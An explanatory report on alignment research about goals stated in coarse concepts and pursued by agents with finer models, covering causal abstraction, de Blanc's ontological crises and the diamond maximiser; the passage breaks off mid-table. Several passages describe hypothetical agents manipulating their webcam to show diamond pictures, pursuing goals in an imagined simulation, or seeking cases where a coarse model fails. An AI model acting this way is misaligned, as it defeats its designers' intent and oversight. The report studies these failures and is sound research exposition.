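# Goals Stated in Coarse Concepts and Pursued by Agents with Finer Models

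## What does it mean to state a goal in coarser terms than the agent plans in?

People usually state goals in terms of large, familiar things, such as a clean room, a diamond or a healthy person. An agent may plan with a much finer model, such as one that tracks the positions of single objects or the bonds between atoms. Before the goal can guide the agent, something must settle which arrangements of these small parts count as the large thing, and whether they are all equally good. Philosophers of science and decision theorists have worked on versions of both questions for decades, and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the ends that people intend, brought the two together.

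### Agents, models and the map between them

An agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. It uses a model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions, and the things, properties and states in that model make up its *ontology*. (In philosophy the word means the study of what exists. Computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality, as Pärnpuu (2016) notes in the thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*.) A *utility function* gives each state a number, higher for states that the agent prefers. Often the agent cannot be sure which state an action will produce. Under the standard rule of decision theory, it then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products.

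Two models can describe the same world at different levels of detail. Pärnpuu's example is water, which a chemist can describe as a collection of molecules or, more finely, as a collection of collections of hydrogen and oxygen atoms. A *coarse-graining map*, written τ, takes each state s of the fine model to the coarse state τ(s) that s counts as. The *cell* of a coarse state x is the set of all fine states that τ sends to x. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, describes coarse-graining as lowering the resolution by grouping microstates that are equivalent in some large-scale property and ignoring the differences within each group.

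The philosopher Christian List has developed a general theory of such maps. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (2022), List treats a level of description as a way of sorting possibilities into classes, where the level's concepts can distinguish between classes but not within them. The map from a lower level to a higher one reaches every higher-level state and usually sends several lower-level states to the same one, which philosophers call multiple realizability. List also observes that levels need not fall into a single order from finer to coarser. Biology and geology may each be coarser than physics while neither is coarser than the other. So the existence of τ between two particular models is an assumption, sometimes a strong one.

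τ also has no unique inverse. *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a paper on the mathematics of agents and their environments, depicts detailed worlds as points on a plane and coarse worlds as neighbourhoods around them. Each point lies in one neighbourhood, but a neighbourhood contains many points, and the map does not single one out. Someone who gives an instruction in coarse terms therefore specifies only a neighbourhood and leaves the choice of a point within it to whoever carries out the instruction.

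In this report, "fine" means finer than the terms of the stated goal. The problem can arise whenever an agent plans with some distinction that the goal ignores, even if the agent does not simulate atoms.

### The robot and the floor

Suppose an owner tells a cleaning robot to leave the floor "clear of dirt". The owner's coarse model has two states, clear and not clear. The robot's model has three, because the robot also tracks where the dirt goes.

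| Fine state | Coarse state | Worth to the owner | Effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt in the bin | Clear | 10 | 3 |
| Dirt down the drain | Clear | −5 | 1 |
| Dirt on the floor | Not clear | 0 | 0 |

When people clear a floor, they put the dirt in the bin 95% of the time and wash it down the drain 5% of the time. The average value of a clear floor is therefore 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−5) = 9.25. This average excludes the penalties for effort, which depend on the route rather than the result and start to matter when a planner compares routes.

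An owner with long experience of clean floors could truthfully report that "clear" is worth 9.25 and "not clear" is worth 0, but this report fits two quite different sets of preferences.

### Inherited value and summary value

Take an owner who, unlike the one in the table, cares about the floor and about nothing else. For this owner the coarse concept is itself the thing that matters, and every fine state takes its worth from the cell it falls in:

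$$U_{\text{fine}}(s) = U_{\text{coarse}}(\tau(s))$$

This is *inherited value*. Bin and drain are worth the same, and a robot that knows which cell a state belongs to knows exactly how good the state is. *Cartesian Frames* gives a similar small example. An agent values an apple at 2, an orange at 2 and chocolate at 3, and can either ask for chocolate or not. The four possible environments differ in which fruit is on offer and whether there is any chocolate. Because the apple and the orange have the same value, the type of fruit doesn't affect the decision, and replacing each snack with its value reduces the four environments to two, one with chocolate and one without.

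The owner in the table is different. This owner cares about the drain as well as the floor, and the worth of "clear" is only a digest of what clear floors have usually involved:

$$U_{\text{coarse}}(x) = \sum_{s:\,\tau(s)=x} U_{\text{fine}}(s)\,P(s \mid \tau(s)=x)$$

This is *summary value*. P is the usual distribution, meaning how often each fine state occurs among the cases that count as x. The order of explanation is now reversed, since the fine values come first and the coarse value follows from them and from people's habits. "Clear" would be worth 2.5 in a household that used the drain half the time, and less than zero in one that used the bin less than a third of the time, even though the owner's tastes are the same in all these households. With inherited value, changing habits could not change the figure, because the average of a constant is that constant.

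Decision theorists have long had both ideas under other names. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that a proposition has "uniform utility" for an agent who does not care how it comes true, which is inherited value applied to a single cell. Schwarz then imagines someone who wants to be free from pain and to be admired. Being in pain and admired has utility 1, and being in pain and not admired has utility −5. If the person thinks they are equally likely to be admired or not when in pain, being in pain has utility −2. If they are 90% sure they would be admired, it has utility 0.4. The value of the coarser proposition, being in pain, changes sign even though what the person ultimately wants stays the same.

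The formula for summary value is essentially the one the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for the desirability of any proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares it with an older approach by the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory needs outcomes that are specific in every respect the agent cares about. "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not specific enough if lemonade is better on hot days, so the theorist has to split it by the weather, and perhaps again by whether the friend who shares the drink prefers cocoa. In effect, Savage requires inherited value from the start, which makes the descriptions of outcomes ever longer. Jeffrey allows propositions at any level of detail and gives the coarse ones average values. These averages obey one mild constraint, which is that a coarse proposition can be neither better than its best realisation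 nor worse than its worst. A figure of 9.25 for "clear" satisfies the constraint because it lies between the worst value, −5, and the best, 10.

That constraint is too weak to recover the fine values from the coarse one. Even someone who knew the 95% figure exactly would have one equation with two unknowns. The bin and drain could be worth 10 and −5, or 9.5 and 4.5. They could also be worth 9 and 14, in which case the owner would prefer the drain, or 9.25 each, which is inherited value.

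Suppose a designer nevertheless assumes that each clear state inherits the owner's summary value of 9.25. This value is 0.75 too low for the bin and 14.25 too high for the drain. Weighted by how often people use each route, the two errors cancel exactly, because 9.25 is the average of the true values under those same weights. Over many ordinary cleanings, the designer's total would therefore agree with the owner's, even though the value for the drain, which people seldom use, is far off. This agreement depends on the robot using the drain about as rarely as people do, but the robot's choice also depends on the drawbacks each route has for it.

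### Two ways for goal and model to differ in grain

A goal can be coarser than the planner's model from the start. This is true of the floor robot and of current systems that turn a person's request into something a robot can execute. *OntoPlan* (2026), a framework for robot task planning, translates requests into goals and constraints for a symbolic planner. If a request doesn't say where an object should go, the system has to choose a suitable surface. In cases like these, the designers can inspect both vocabularies in advance. They can write out τ, notice that two states share a cell, and ask the owner about the drain. *OntoPlan*'s tests assumed a complete, fully observable symbolic model of the scene, so the system did not have to build its fine states from camera images.

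The situation is different when an agent's model becomes finer while its goal stays the same. For example, the robot might begin with the owner's two states and only later learn that dirt can go to two places. List describes work in economics and psychology that represents a growth in awareness this way, by replacing a coarse partition with a finer one. When the designers wrote the goal, the model had one state called "clear" with one number attached, so the question of whether that number was a constant or an average could not come up within the model. It comes up only afterwards, when the designers may no longer be present, and the robot cannot answer it from the number alone.

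A new model can also drop the old model's concepts instead of subdividing them. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. Its designers then replace the classical model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The agent's goal may not be well defined in the new model, and the agent cannot plan towards the goal until something repairs it.

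Pärnpuu points out that some changes of model alter the context without changing the level of detail, as when a robot learns that a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and an insult in another. Those changes also raise problems for goals, but a map from finer states to coarser ones is the wrong tool for them.

### Where the question came from

Pärnpuu credits de Blanc with the first definition of the problem. De Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also sketched a remedy: evaluating each new state through the old states it most resembles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI alignment, called the problem "ontology identification". His standard example, from *Diamond maximizer* (2015), is an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. He chose a clearly defined goal so that nobody could attribute the difficulty to the complexity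 of human values. John Wentworth later recast alignment as a whole as a problem of translating between the concepts people think in and the structure of an AI system's model, whatever that structure turns out to be.

The number of possible states is one obstacle to answering all three by having people state their goals in the finest terms available. A floor of a hundred tiles, each with or without dirt, has 2^100 states, about 1.3 × 10^30, even without tracking where the dirt went. No one can assign a value to each state individually, and any rule that assigns values in bulk has to group the states, which still requires choosing a coarse-graining map.

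The designers also have to understand the terms. De Blanc points out that a programmer who assigns a utility to each state by hand needs an ontology that the programmer can comprehend. Programmers can normally comprehend an ontology they designed, but they may well not comprehend one that an agent has learned from experience. Even a perfectly legible physical model would have no entry for "dirt". The owner knows the goal in terms of floors and dirt, so a specification in terms of molecules could only be somebody's attempt to translate that knowledge.

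De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory to define the goal over sensor readings, even though they are detailed and stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. An agent's designers care about its effects on its surroundings, and the agent may learn to manipulate a signal that stands in for those effects.

Nobody knows what the finest terms are. List remarks that whenever scientists believed they had reached the basic constituents of nature, later discoveries revealed smaller ones: electrons, protons and neutrons inside the atom, then smaller particles, and perhaps strings below those. A goal written in 1900 in terms of indivisible atoms would have become coarse within a few decades.

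## When does a coarse description hold up as a model of its own?

A coarse description is a model of its own if, given the coarse state and the action, knowing the fine state would not improve a prediction of the next coarse state. For example, someone who knows that a floor is clean can usually predict how it will look tomorrow without knowing anything about molecules. Many ways of grouping fine states lack this property. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have devised several tests for it, which differ mainly in how many of an agent's possible actions they cover.

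The tests measure how well a coarse description predicts, not the worth of the states it describes. The floor may stay clear for equally long whether the dirt goes in the bin or down the drain. If so, "clear" predicts well even for an owner who hates dirt going down the drain, so a sound coarse model doesn't show that the value of a coarse state is inherited. But an unsound model is a problem even for an owner who cares only about the floor, because a robot that relies on it will make wrong predictions about the floor.

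### Lumpability

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Suppose an observer groups the states into cells and records only which cell the system is in. The record is itself a Markov chain, however the system starts, if all the states in a cell have the same total probability of moving to each other cell. A chain that meets this condition is *lumpable*. In symbols, for any two states s and s′ in the same cell, and for every cell C,

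$$\sum_{t \in C} P(s \to t) = \sum_{t \in C} P(s' \to t)$$

Suppose a system has three states, a, b and c, grouped into the cells {a, b} and {c}. If the system moves to c with probability 0.1 per step from either a or b, the coarse chain is exact, because the probability of leaving {a, b} is 0.1 no matter how the system moves between a and b or who controls those moves.

Now let b move to c with probability 0.5 instead. If the system is equally likely to be in a or b, the coarse rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. Like the figure of 9.25 for a clear floor, this is an average over a particular mix. An agent that can control which state the system is in can raise the rate to 0.5 by steering it into b or lower the rate to 0.1 by keeping it in a, though the coarse description is the same in both cases.

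The rate of leaving the cell can drift even if nobody interferes. Suppose systems never move between a and b. Systems that start in b leave sooner, so after one step 64% of those still in the cell are in a, and the rate has dropped to 0.24. A step later it is 0.19. An observer would need to know how long a system had been in the cell to predict its next move, and the coarse state doesn't record that.

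Other fields have similar conditions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes one from neuroscience, in which two fine brain states can share a coarse label only if the probability of each behaviour would be the same whichever state an experimenter put the brain into. A stricter version, for systems that change over time, also requires states that share a label now to share one at the next step. Statistical physics has a related rule called macroscopic invariance.

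### Acting and then coarsening

A plain Markov chain doesn't represent actions, so researchers use *structural causal models* to study systems that someone acts on. These models consist of variables and equations that determine each variable from others, except for background variables, whose values come from outside the model. A full set of background values is a *context*. An *intervention* replaces the equations for one or more variables with chosen values. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) compares a series of increasingly strict definitions of when one causal model is a coarse version of another.

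The *exact transformation*, which Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses the map τ from fine states to coarse states and another map, ω, from fine interventions to coarse ones. For every permitted fine intervention, carrying it out in the fine model and applying τ to the outcome must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out in the coarse model.

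Their example is a vote among 99 people, split into three groups of 33, where a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The coarse model contains only the advertisements, each group's total and the winner. All members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities, so the coarse model predicts correctly whichever advertisements the campaign runs.

Beckers and Halpern find this definition too lenient. Two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other if each has only one context with nonzero probability and the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. Permitting fewer interventions makes the definition easier to satisfy. A free choice of ω can also hide differences between models. For example, suppose X₁ determines X₂ in one model, and the two are independent in another. Each model is an exact transformation of the other if ω pairs "set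 X₁" in the first with "set both to the same value" in the second.

Their own definition, *τ-abstraction*, removes this freedom. The map τ has to reach every coarse state, the two routes have to agree in every context instead of only in their probabilities, and τ alone determines how interventions correspond. To find the counterpart of a fine intervention, take all the fine states in which the chosen variables have their chosen values, and apply τ to each. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states in which certain coarse variables have certain values, the counterpart is the intervention that sets those variables to those values. Otherwise there is no counterpart. Write i for a permitted fine intervention, u for a context, and M(u, i) for the state that results. The requirement is then

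$$\tau\big(M_{\text{fine}}(u, i)\big) = M_{\text{coarse}}\big(\tau_U(u), \omega_\tau(i)\big)$$

where τ_U translates contexts and ω_τ(i) is the counterpart of i.

An abstraction is *strong* if this holds for every fine intervention that has a counterpart, and if every possible coarse intervention is one of those counterparts. A *constructive* abstraction is a strong one in which each coarse variable summarises a separate cluster of fine variables, as a group's total summarises its members' votes. The coarse model may leave out some fine variables. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most useful in practice.

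### Actions with no coarse counterpart

Suppose someone bribes voter 3 to vote for the proposition. The total for that voter's group can now be anything from 1 to 33. The bribe neither sets the total to a particular number nor leaves it alone, so it has no coarse counterpart. The coarse model makes no prediction about it, even though one bribe is enough to change the winner of a vote that would otherwise have been 49 to 50.

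In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the coarse model gives a wrong prediction. The fine model describes an object by its velocity, height and mass, and the coarse model by its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass alone still allows every combination of energies, since some velocity and height would produce each one. The definition therefore matches an intervention on mass alone with no intervention in the coarse model, which predicts that the energies won't change. But if velocity and height stay the same, doubling the mass doubles both energies. Beckers and Halpern restore a sound abstraction by forbidding interventions on mass alone, so that an agent must set all three variables or none.

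Mismatches also occur in the other direction. For example, a coarse model of a 100 by 100 pixel grid might count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. These halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. No fine intervention sets one count and leaves the other completely free.

All these coarse models are sound only for a restricted list of actions. A scientist can often justify the list because nobody can perform the other actions or because they don't matter to the study. When the model guides an agent, the list is an assumption about what the agent can do. The voting model is sound for a campaign that can only buy advertisements, but it would no longer pass the test if the campaign learned to bribe individual voters.

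### Total cholesterol

A coarse action can also correspond to several finer actions with opposite effects. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend cholesterol-lowering diets. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The invented risks are as follows.

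| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In this population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Among people with medium total cholesterol, 61% have heart disease, because most of them have the harmful mix of low HDL and high LDL. But 61% is the wrong prediction for anyone whose total cholesterol a doctor raises from low to medium. Their risk falls from 40% to 10% if the treatment raises HDL, and doubles to 80% if it raises LDL.

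Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*. A randomised trial, the usual protection against misleading correlations, would give a definite result for whichever treatment the researchers used, but the data would not show that another treatment with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect. Without more information, a careful analyst can report the whole range of effects, average over guesses about the treatment, or answer "can't tell".

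Spirtes and Scheines contrast this with a case in which both medium mixes carry a risk of 0.3. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on another illness in the example, whose probability is 0.9 with high HDL and 0.2 with low HDL. The same coarse variable can therefore be adequate for predicting one outcome and useless for another. The effect on heart disease is definite only because the two risks are exactly equal, and faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal inference, treats such exact balances as too unlikely to consider. Spirtes and Scheines have to relax that assumption to allow for coarse variables that work.

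In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) discuss a study of how restaurant dishes affect body mass index, in which a researcher might combine carbohydrate, fat and protein into calories. Their formula counts 4 calories per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat, so 90 grams of carbohydrate have the same number of calories as 40 grams of fat. Combining the nutrients is safe if they affect body mass only through calories. Checking this against the formal definitions requires both a fine model and a coarse one, and Xia and Bareinboim point out that researchers usually have neither. They propose using neural networks to learn the coarse model from limited data, given some information about how the variables are related.

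### Approximate abstraction

Few coarse models in science are exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific. Earlier researchers had condensed detailed maps of wind and sea temperature into a few coarse states, one of which matched El Niño. The resulting model predicted temperatures only approximately.

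Beckers and colleagues measure how far such a model is from exact by comparing two coarse states for each permitted fine intervention and each context. One is reached by acting and then coarsening, the other by coarsening and then acting. The model's error is the largest distance between these states, with the contexts of the two models matched to make this error as small as possible. An error of zero means that the abstraction is exact. The researcher chooses how to measure distance and can assign zero weight to a variable that is of no interest.

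Coarsening an approximate model can magnify its small errors. A fine model that gets one vote in 99 wrong is nearly perfect as a record of votes, but in a close election its coarse version has the wrong winner. Beckers and colleagues therefore include a factor for how much τ magnifies fine errors. The factor is unnecessary when someone derives an exact coarse model first and then approximates it.

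The worst case is often a strange one. Someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost certainly spread the warmth fairly evenly. Beckers and colleagues therefore offer another measure, which uses an *intervention distribution*, the probability of each fine intervention given the coarse intervention it carries out. For each coarse intervention, they average the distances, weighted by these probabilities, and then take the largest average.

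These weights have the same role as the usual distribution in the formula for summary value. In the three-state chain, they can make the average error small even when the error for one state is large. Suppose that people who put the system into {a, b} choose a 95% of the time and b 5% of the time. The coarse rate of moving to c is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.12. The average error in this rate is 0.038, but the error for b is 0.38, ten times as large. As with the drain, an agent that preferred b would face the larger error every time.

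### Coarse plans and how agents carry them out

Causal abstraction compares the results of interventions, but an agent usually needs a sequence of actions, each of which may take several smaller steps. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) extends the idea to such agents. It describes the coarse and fine levels in the situation calculus, a logical language for stating when an action is possible and what it changes. A *refinement mapping* connects the levels by assigning each coarse action a program of fine actions, which may leave some choices open, and each coarse fact a condition in fine terms.

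In their example, an agent has to take a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The coarse level has major routes and a single action called "deliver". The fine level has individual roads, closures and weather, and refines "deliver" into unloading the shipment and getting a signature. The coarse fact "delivered" means both steps have happened.

The coarse theory is a *sound* abstraction if every situation the fine theory allows has a coarse match. Two situations match if the same coarse facts hold in both, the same coarse actions are possible, and they still match after the agent carries out any of those actions. If a sound coarse theory implies that a plan reaches a coarse goal, the fine theory implies that some way of carrying out the plan reaches it. Every way of carrying out the plan leads to the same coarse facts, so the agent can work out the details of each step separately without revising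 earlier steps. This can reduce search by an amount that grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

In a *complete* abstraction, conversely, if the fine theory proves that some way of carrying out a coarse plan reaches a coarse goal, the coarse theory proves that the plan reaches it. The delivery example is sound but not complete. Priority shipments are not allowed to take route B. The fine theory implies that this shipment has priority, because it is express, but the coarse theory doesn't determine whether it does. So the coarse theory allows a delivery by route B that the fine theory rules out. Adding the shipment's priority and a full list of route connections to the coarse theory makes it complete. If completeness were the only guarantee, an agent would have to check each coarse plan against the fine theory before relying on it.

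Neither guarantee covers anything the coarse language leaves out. Suppose "clear the floor" refines into a choice between the bin and the drain. If the coarse theory mentions only whether the floor is clear, both choices lead to the same coarse facts, so the theory can be sound and still let the robot pick either one. Soundness also covers only the situations the agent reaches by completing coarse actions. An agent that unloads the shipment and drives off without a signature is no longer following the mapping, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

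Engineers can now partly automate the check for soundness. Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli (2026), in *An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions*, reduce soundness to three requirements on the fine theory. It must imply the coarse description of the starting point, the coarse preconditions must hold exactly when the corresponding programs can run, and the coarse effects must match exactly what those programs do. They report that one coarse action frequently leads to several different coarse states. In their travel-booking example, paying for a hotel room adds 100 reward points only if the customer has applied a reward plan, so a single "book a room" action could leave different balances. When the check fails, the engineer has to split the action or add coarse facts that distinguish the results. The check would not flag the drain, because using the drain leaves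 the floor in the same coarse state as using the bin.

### Testing the tests

Méloux and colleagues (2026) tested which metrics can distinguish a sound coarse model from an unsound one. They assembled ten simulated systems with coarse explanations that experts accept. One pairs a gas of individual particles with the gas laws, another simulated animals with equations for predator and prey numbers, and others electronic circuits with the logic they carry out. For each system, they built the map between the two models by hand, then made faulty versions by altering a model, the map or the conditions in which it applies. They ran more than thirty metrics on the results. A good metric's rescaled error had to be at most 0.10 for a valid abstraction and at least 0.15 for an invalid one.

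Metrics based on causal abstraction separated the two groups best. Metrics that compared the two models' outputs, probability distributions, sensitivity to inputs or internal information were unreliable. Méloux and colleagues show why most clearly in six small experiments, using faults designed to escape ordinary observation. In one, the fine system doubles a number x and then adds 3. The faulty coarse model triples x, takes two thirds of the result and adds 3, so it always gives the right final answer and is wrong only about the middle step. In another, a hidden backup path affects the output only when someone disturbs two variables that the coarse model ignores.

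Only the metric that Méloux and colleagues introduce, the *causal abstraction error*, detected all six faults. It samples interventions at random and averages the disagreement between the two routes. It also disturbs the fine variables that the coarse model leaves out, to test whether they make a difference. Without these disturbances, the metric missed the backup path and a hidden resource that changed the number of prey. Interchange intervention accuracy, a measure from neural network research that checks only outputs, detected two of the six.

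The case for acting on a system instead of just watching it is convincing, because several of the faults, by construction, cannot be detected by watching alone. The evidence for this metric is weaker. Its inventors also designed the benchmark, all the coarse models in it are deterministic, and only two of the ten systems had ignored variables that could be disturbed. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could pass.

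About 30 interventions were enough to detect a fault in most systems, but rare faults took more. In one experiment, small neural networks ranked the items in a list, and the faulty coarse model was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. For a list of length ℓ, this happens on average once in ℓ random trials, and detecting the fault reliably took about 2.5ℓ interventions. In general, the number of tests needed is proportional to 1/p, where p is the fraction of cases in which the model is wrong. A coarse model that fails in one case in a million would probably pass a hundred thousand random tests. That is reassuring if the agent's future actions resemble the random ones, but an agent that benefits from the failure has a reason to look for the case that causes it.

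Some faults never appear in normal operation. In another of the six experiments, a variable can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the system's own inputs only produce 0 or 2. The correct coarse model switches its output on when the variable reaches 2, and the faulty one when it reaches 1. The two models agree about everything the system does by itself, so no record of its past behaviour could show which is right. They disagree if someone sets the variable to 1.

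## What happens to a goal when the agent's model outgrows its terms?

An agent may replace its model with a better one that doesn't include the things its goal refers to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, though in the best-known thought experiment on the subject, the agent doesn't notice a problem. It keeps choosing actions by its old goal, for the sake of a world that almost certainly doesn't exist.

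### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from a website about mathematics and AI alignment, works through Yudkowsky's example of an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds with four others of its kind, and the amount of diamond is the number of such atoms. The article adapts AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with practically unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs and rewards, and favours the simpler ones that fit the evidence. The adapted agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated universes of classical atoms that follow the physics of about 1900.

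This restriction makes the goal easy to write down. Every hypothesis represents carbon atoms in a known format, so a short program can count the diamond in any future the agent predicts. The agent takes the action with the highest expected amount of diamond. The designers also supply a fixed rule for working out what the agent's webcam would show in each universe, so the agent can learn from what it sees.

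Then the webcam shows the results of experiments on atomic nuclei. A person might decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and keep counting. Arbital calls this *rebinding*, which means redefining a goal's terms so that they refer to things in the new model. AIXI-atomic has no procedure for it. The agent can update on evidence only by shifting probability among the hypotheses it already has, none of which contains a nucleus. Most of them predict the wrong images and lose probability. The simplest surviving hypothesis is that the universe is made of classical atoms and contains an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

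Under this hypothesis, the carbon in front of the webcam is only part of a simulation, and the program counts only the classical atoms outside it. The agent therefore picks whichever actions it expects to produce the most diamond outside the simulation. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do, but the agent would have no reason to make the diamond its designers wanted.

An agent that can believe in quarks may behave in the same way. Suppose it gives universes of classical atoms a tiny probability p, and its utility function returns the same constant c for every universe made of quarks. The expected utility of an action a is then

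$$EU(a) = (1-p)\,c + p \cdot E[\text{diamond} \mid \text{classical atoms}, a]$$

The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the choice, even if p is one in a billion. The agent would prefer an action expected to add one classical carbon atom to a diamond in the improbable universe over turning a mountain into ordinary diamond. A neutral default value for unfamiliar states would therefore make the agent act on its least likely beliefs, rather than make it harmless as a designer might hope.

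Today's designers know about quarks but may not know what lies beneath them. According to Arbital, a more mundane version of the problem should also arise long before any new physics, when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Realistic agents would switch between levels of description anyway, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. Arbital reported no known candidate formula for rebinding, and no known way to do probability theory with such multi-level maps even with infinite computing power. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they model, still listed both as open problems.

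### Goals defined over sensory input

The original AIXI never faces this crisis, because its goal is to maximise a reward signal whose format stays the same when its best hypothesis changes. Each hypothesis is a program that takes actions as input and outputs predicted sense data and rewards. AIXI can check these predictions without knowing what anything else in the program represents.

For the same reason, nobody can give AIXI a goal about diamonds. A successful program may well contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. In Arbital's most extreme example, the program simulates a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out the next bits of AIXI's input. A diamond counter would have to find that civilisation and decode its thoughts. The designers can therefore only define the goal by patterns in the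 input. If they asked for pictures of diamonds, the agent could build a device that took over its webcam and showed such pictures, which is the kind of manipulation that worried de Blanc.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends this approach by showing how to define optimal behaviour in AIXI for a general class of utility functions. These can be more complicated than a sum of rewards, but they are still functions of the agent's history of actions and observations. Designers can therefore score what the agent observes in more ways, but they still can't directly score a diamond that it never observes.

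Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), point out another problem with building an agent around its inputs. Such an agent could hypothesize that the world behaves normally until every pixel of its camera goes black, and then follows different laws. "Every pixel is black" is a simple condition on the input, so this hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than the normal one, and the agent has to take it seriously. It would be unsure whether covering its camera would change the laws of physics.

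Arbital also discusses restricting the agent, as a compromise, to models in which a program can look up causes. The program could then search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for things that match a description, such as being bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The program would run again whenever the model changed. If it found several candidates, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant. But the agent also has to locate "programmer" in its new model, so the same problem could recur.

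One commenter on the article objects that the thought experiment is artificial, because defining value directly in a hard-coded model is an obvious dead end. The commenter argues that an agent that had learned from perception what a programmer is could use the same process to recognise one under a new physical theory. This is a fair objection to AIXI-atomic as a model of real systems. But it depends on the agent learning the same concept again in the new model, and the new concept could match the old one on typical diamonds but differ on unusual ones. The commenter also accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

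### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc tries to keep a goal about the world and translate it by a fixed procedure. A programmer would write a utility function for one model that people can understand. Before anyone switches the agent on, the procedure would translate that function into every other model the agent might adopt.

The method applies to *finite state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action x, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on x and the current state. A transition matrix Tˣ gives these probabilities for each action. The model then produces a sensor reading that depends only on the new state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each reading.

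Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over old states, so it is a coarse-graining map that can hedge. The translated utility of a new state s, written U∘φ, is the average utility of the old states it might count as:

$$(U \circ \varphi)(s) = \sum_{x \in O_0} U(x)\,\varphi(x \mid s)$$

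When φ maps each new state to a single old state, this reduces to the formula for inherited value. The method therefore assumes that the value the old model gave a cell applies to every new state in it.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and the names of the states should make no difference.
2. If the two models are *isomorphic*, meaning that they are identical except for the names of their states, φ should match each state with its exact counterpart.
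3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly such a match.

The third requirement matters most, because an agent's new model is rarely an exact copy of its old one. De Blanc argues that since both models describe the same reality, each should resemble it, and therefore the other.

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, for example, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The prediction should agree with the new model's own. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc's method chooses the pair of maps that minimises the total disagreement:

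$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1})\Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each sensor term, which makes the dimensions disagree. This version follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

D is the sum, over all starting states, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the possible results i. If the true result is certain, this is −ln q, where q is the probability that the approximation gives to that result. The divergence is zero for a perfect prediction and infinite if the approximation gives zero probability to something that does happen.

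### A corridor of four squares that turns out to have five

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and then discovers that there are five. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between.

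A hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements, found the following φ. Squares are numbered from the left, and each column gives the probabilities that a new square counts as each old square.

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
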